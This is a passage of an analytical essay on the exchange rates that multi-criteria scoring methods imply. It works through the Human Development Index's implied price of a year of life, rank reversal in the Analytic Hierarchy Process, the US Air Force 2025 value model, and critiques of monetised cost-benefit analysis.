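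(actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum),

with these limits:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling a child can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| Yearly income per person | $100 | $75,000 |

For income, UNDP uses logarithms of all three values, on the assumption that each extra dollar does less to expand what people are able to do. It averages the two schooling scores into one education score. If H, E and Y are the scores for health, education and income, then

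HDI = (H × E × Y)^(1/3).

The Human Development Index (HDI) is the geometric mean of a country's scores for health (H), education (E) and income (Y). Until 2010 the UN Development Programme used the arithmetic mean, (H + E + Y)/3. The geometric mean is lower whenever the three scores are unequal. Benin, for example, scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, so its HDI is 0.515, whereas the arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

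Neither formula mentions a price for a year of life, but both imply one. Under the geometric mean, a small rise dL in life expectancy L changes the logarithm of the HDI by ⅓ × dL/(L − 20). A small rise dy in income y changes it by ⅓ × dy/(y ln(y/100)). A loss of one exactly offsets a gain in the other when

dy/dL = y ln(y/100) / (L − 20).

With today's limits, the arithmetic mean would instead give y ln(750)/65, or about 10 per cent of income in every country. The table applies both formulas to 2023 data for Benin and Kuwait from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

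| | Benin | Kuwait |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 60.8 years | 80.4 years |
| Yearly income per person | $3,806 | $56,612 |
| Income worth one year of life, geometric mean | $339 | $5,941 |
| Income worth one year of life, arithmetic mean | $388 | $5,766 |
| Rise in HDI from one more year of life | 0.0042 | 0.0047 |
| Rise in HDI from $100 more income | 0.0012 | 0.0001 |

The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the 2010 HDI formula because it greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones. He warned that a poor country's HDI could rise even as its health system collapsed, if its economy grew a little. He also thought the index valued schooling far above its economic return. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling now adds the same amount to the HDI as $1,170 more in yearly income or 3.4 more years of life.

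Most of the gap between Benin and Kuwait comes from the logarithm of income rather than the geometric mean. A year of life is worth about 17 times as many dollars in Kuwait under the new formula, but it would be worth 15 times as many under the old one. Ravallion's objection is much stronger for countries close to the minimum income. In a country with an income of $200 per person and a life expectancy of 60, a year of life would be worth about $20 under the arithmetic mean and about $3.50 under the geometric mean.

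The index's developers replied that it measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and does not put a price on human life. The last two rows of the table partly support this. A year of life raises the HDI almost as much in Benin as in Kuwait, while $100 raises it about 16 times as much in Benin. So the difference between the countries lies mainly in how much the index counts a dollar, and many people would agree that a dollar does more for the poor.

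But this reply does not justify the rate within Benin. A government that wanted to raise its HDI would still give up a year of life expectancy for anything over $339 per person. It is not obvious whether that is too little, since someone who gave up $339 a year for 60.8 years would pay about 5.4 years' income for one extra year of life.

The limits also affect the rate. The two maximums cancel out, for the same reason that a change of unit doesn't affect comparisons between products of scores, but the minimums do not. UNDP sets the minimum life expectancy at 20 because no country fell below that in the twentieth century. UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) used 25. Going back to 25 would raise the value of a year of life in Benin from $339 to $387. This value therefore depends partly on the worst life expectancy of the last century, which has no bearing on how much a year of life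 matters to people in Benin today.

UNDP does not count income above a maximum of $75,000, which nine countries exceeded in 2023. In those countries, no amount of extra income can make up for even a small fall in life expectancy.

These rates affect how people interpret changes in the index. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. In Benin, a rise of 0.001 could mean about three more months of life expectancy or $80 more income per person. The 2026 report also introduces a Nature Relationship Index. Countries with low and very high HDIs have almost the same score on it, 0.62 and 0.61, but different strengths. Whether those strengths balance depends on how much each should count.

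### Rank reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process

The HDI uses the same limits for every country, and they stay fixed when a country joins the list. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, adding an option can change the exchange rates between criteria. This is because users compare the options in pairs on each criterion, and the standard version turns their answers into shares that add up to 1.

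In 1983 Belton and Gear showed the effect this last step can have. They scored three options on three equally weighted criteria, then added an exact copy of option B.

| Option | Scores | Result with three options | Result with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 9, 8) | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| B | (9, 1, 9) | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| Copy of B | (9, 1, 9) | | 0.289 |
| C | (1, 1, 1) | 0.079 | 0.057 |

B leads at first, but adding the copy puts A ahead, even though nobody has changed their mind about any pair of options or the importance of any criterion.

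The ranking reverses because adding the copy changes the totals by which the scores are divided. The totals on the three criteria rise from 11, 11 and 18 to 20, 12 and 27. The value of a point on the first criterion therefore falls from 1/11 to 1/20, while the value of a point on the second falls only from 1/11 to 1/12. The copy thus reduces the value of points mainly on the criteria where B is strong. To keep the original exchange rates, the user would have to change the weights from one third each to about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34, and B would then stay ahead of A.

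James Dyer concluded in 1990 that AHP rankings were "arbitrary". His remedy was to make the weights and scores refer to the same range of outcomes. If the worst score on each criterion becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, A totals 1.875 and B totals 2, and adding a copy of B changes neither total. The weights then have to be swing weights. His diagnosis is convincing because people who say that two criteria are equally important have usually not considered what the scores add up to.

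Saaty, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, replies that adding an option should sometimes reverse a ranking. He borrows an example in which a woman is choosing between two hats. When the shop assistant finds a second copy of one hat, the woman chooses the other, because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat. In Saaty's version, she gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. The more stylish hat scores 0.6 to the other's 0.4 at first, but about 0.25 to 0.51 after the copy appears.

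Her choice is reasonable, but it does not justify the reversal in Belton and Gear's case, where all the judgements stay the same and only the divisors change. In her example, Saaty changes her judgements of rareness between the two calculations, so that she first finds the hats equally rare and later finds the unique hat six times as rare as the other. Any method would allow a hat's total to fall when its score for rareness falls.

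Another of his examples, taken from Ernest Forman, comes closer. A company values Jack above Susan because he has computer skills it badly needs, although she is better at everything else. After it hires John, who also has those skills, it values Susan more. Here a similar option does change how much a skill matters. But a second identical car at a dealer's usually makes no difference to a buyer. The formula makes the same adjustment in both cases, so the user has to know which kind of case it is.

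Saaty partly accepts this. He recommends a different mode, which rates options against fixed standards, for people experienced enough to set them. He also says that dividing by the best score on each criterion instead of the total prevents reversals if the weights stay fixed. That works for the copy of B, since A then totals 2 and B about 2.11 with or without it, but it doesn't work for every new option. An option scoring (18, 1, 1) would double the best score on the first criterion, which would reduce B's total to about 1.61 and A's only to 1.94, putting A ahead. To prevent this, the user would have to keep the old best score as a fixed standard.

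Saaty answers the charge of arbitrariness by describing a meeting in Porto where groups had less than two hours to rank 19 toasters. Only the group using AHP finished, and four of its top five toasters matched the ranking in the consumer magazine *Which?*. This is some evidence that the method is practical, but weaker evidence about the weights, because the group and the magazine could agree on most of the best toasters while giving very different weights to price and evenness of toasting.

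Vargas, in *Comparison of Three Multicriteria Decision Making Theories*, presents the dispute as a philosophical difference over rank reversal, which AHP accepts and multiattribute utility theory rules out. He notes that many practitioners of multiattribute utility theory mistake its scaling constants for measures of importance. His own example seems to make the same mistake, because he rescales the AHP scores for four business plans to run from 0 to 1 but keeps the AHP weights. Both methods rank the plans in the same order, but the original scores had ranges of similar width on all four criteria, between 0.41 and 0.60, so rescaling hardly changed the exchange rates between the criteria.

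### An Air Force model with 134 attributes

In 1995 the chief of staff of the US Air Force ordered a study of the forces the country would need in 30 years. *Foundations 2025*, an article by Parnell and colleagues about the study's central model, reports that more than 200 military experts took part for over a year. They proposed 43 systems, including a spoken-language translator, armed microbots and a defence against asteroids.

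*An Operational Analysis for Air Force 2025* (Jackson, Jones and Lehmkuhl, 1996) compared 43 systems on 134 attributes. The analysts considered using AHP but thought it would need too many comparisons. Comparing the systems in pairs would take 903 judgements for each attribute, or about 121,000 in all.

Instead, they built a tree with "achieve air and space dominance" at the top. Below it are three functions (awareness, reach and power), which divide into eight tasks and eventually into the 134 attributes. A curve for each attribute turns performance into a score. For example, a system that identifies 83 per cent of targets correctly might score 92. The weights within each branch add up to 1, and an attribute's final weight is the product of the weights along the path from the top of the tree to that attribute.

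Multiplying weights down a tree creates exchange rates that nobody has considered directly. In an illustration by Jackson and colleagues, one attribute has weights of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.45 along its branch, which multiply to 0.1575. Another, on a neighbouring branch, has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 1, which multiply to 0.15. A point on the first is therefore worth 1.05 points on the second. The people who chose the weights compared tasks with tasks and attributes with others on the same branch, but never had to compare these two.

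A system scores 0 on any attribute that does not apply to it. This favours systems that do many jobs, because a weapon that does one job perfectly can score no more than the weight on that job. The five highest-scoring systems included a global information management system and a global surveillance system. These five may well have been the best investments, but a force also needs specialised systems that complement each other, and adding up each system's merits separately cannot show which combination works best.

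Jackson and colleagues report that no reasonable change in the weights affected their conclusions about which systems ranked highest. They used weights from two groups of people and considered six imagined futures. This check is useful, and few scoring systems receive one as thorough. But it doesn't test the curves, and an error in them could affect the ranking under every set of weights.

Smith and Dyer argued about the curves. Smith thought preferential independence was enough to justify adding the scores, but Dyer answered that curves drawn separately have to measure strength of preference. Jackson and colleagues describe the curves as measuring strength of preference, explaining that a straight line means each increase in performance is worth as much as the one before.

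Adding such curves also requires difference independence, which failed when better health was worth more in a longer life. It could also fail in the Air Force model, which scores target identification partly on accuracy and partly on speed, because a fast answer is worth little if it is usually wrong. Suppose a system's true value is its accuracy score multiplied by its speed score. A system with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 is then worth 0.09, and one with 0.4 on both is worth 0.16. An equally weighted sum puts the first system ahead by 1.0 to 0.8. Logarithmic curves would fix this, but nobody would draw one after being told that value rises in a straight line with accuracy.

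### Money as the common unit

Cost-benefit analysis avoids points by expressing every consequence in money. If a new road saves travel time and increases pollution, the analyst gives each hour and each tonne a price, then adds the results to the construction cost. To combine different years, the analyst calculates the net present value,

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t and r is the discount rate. The discount rate is also an exchange rate, between money now and money later. At 3 per cent, €1 in 30 years counts for 41 cents today. At 5 per cent, it counts for 23 cents.

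Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, argues that a shared currency puts the accounts in common units but not the preferences. Money starts as one criterion among several, then becomes the measure of all the others. The prices add up to a valid total in euros, but a euro of environmental damage may matter less to someone than a euro of lost safety, and a euro may matter less to one person than to another.

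He describes several ways this can go wrong. An increase from €10 million to €11 million may matter more than one from €100 million to €101 million. The people running a project may want more time to finish it while the sales department wants it sooner, so a single price per day misrepresents what at least one of them wants. And if one person gains €1 million from a plan and another loses €1 million, the total is zero whether or not the second person accepts the plan.

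The most serious objection is that a euro can matter more to some people than to others. If a road brings richer residents €1 million and costs poorer residents €900,000, its net benefit is €100,000. If an extra euro matters twice as much to the poorer residents, the road does more harm than good. The two taxes whose ranking reversed when an analyst stopped adding up money are another example of this weakness. Some of Wolfert's other cases are easier to handle. An analyst can let the price of a day vary with the length of the project, and sums that are small relative to people's incomes are unlikely to change the value of a euro much.

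One argument for explicit prices is that people can see and dispute them. Anyone who thinks Wolfert's example price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide is too low can say so. But few readers of the HDI know that it implicitly values a year of life in Benin at $339.

Consistent prices can also prevent waste, whatever the right price is. Suppose one government department values a tonne of emissions at €150 and spends €140,000 on removing 1,000 tonnes. Another values a tonne at €50, so it rejects a scheme that would remove emissions for €60 a tonne. If that scheme is large enough, the same €140,000 would remove about 2,333 tonnes there. Using a single price in both departments would have exposed the mistake. This argument does not depend on money being a measure of satisfaction.

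Smith and Dyer describe a more personal form of pricing, in which a person compares an option with a standard one and states how much money would make up for the difference. This method does not require preferences to be additive, but it becomes laborious with many options. They warn that it may be unrealistic in the public sector, where the expert who understands a criterion may be far removed from the body that pays.

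Wolfert would replace prices with each person's own scores, from 0 for the least preferred outcome to 100 for the most preferred. He would also exclude any plan that falls below somebody's minimum on any criterion. These minimums are useful because a total can hide a result that someone finds unacceptable. But they give every participant a veto, and a strict enough minimum could rule out every plan.

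His method for combining scores has the fault he finds in other methods. He rightly says that putting two criteria on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make a tenth of a point on one equal to a tenth on the other. But he converts the scores to z-scores, which in his example about costs and delays implied a price of about €26,500 a day that nobody had agreed to pay. His method therefore also implies prices, and they can change when someone adds an option.

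### Judging an implied rate

Working out an implied rate can reveal a mistake without showing what the rate should be. In Belton and Gear's case, adding a copy of B changed the value of points, which was a mistake because the copy gave no one a reason to value the criteria differently. This objection is decisive even if nobody knows how much the first criterion should count. Two departments that put different prices on the same tonne of emissions are also making a mistake, but if they used the same price, it could still be far too high or too low.

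Criticising a consistent rate requires evidence from outside the formula, and the relevant evidence depends on what the score is for. Suppose a survey found that people in Benin would give up $600 of yearly income for another year of life. That would be a good reason to reject $339 as a summary of their preferences. It would be a weaker objection to an index of capabilities, because people may value a year of life for reasons other than what it enables them to do. UNDP would then need to explain how much capability a year of life provides compared with a dollar, which cannot be derived from historical limits on life expectancy.

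Cost-benefit analysis has a similar problem with prices, which analysts often estimate from what people pay or say they would pay. Richer people can afford to pay more to avoid the same risk, so an estimate may describe people's choices accurately and still be a poor guide to how much a government should spend on protecting each person. Long use of a scoring system does not justify its exchange rates either. Most people who consult a published ranking have never seen its exchange rates, so their trust in the ranking is not evidence that they would accept those rates.
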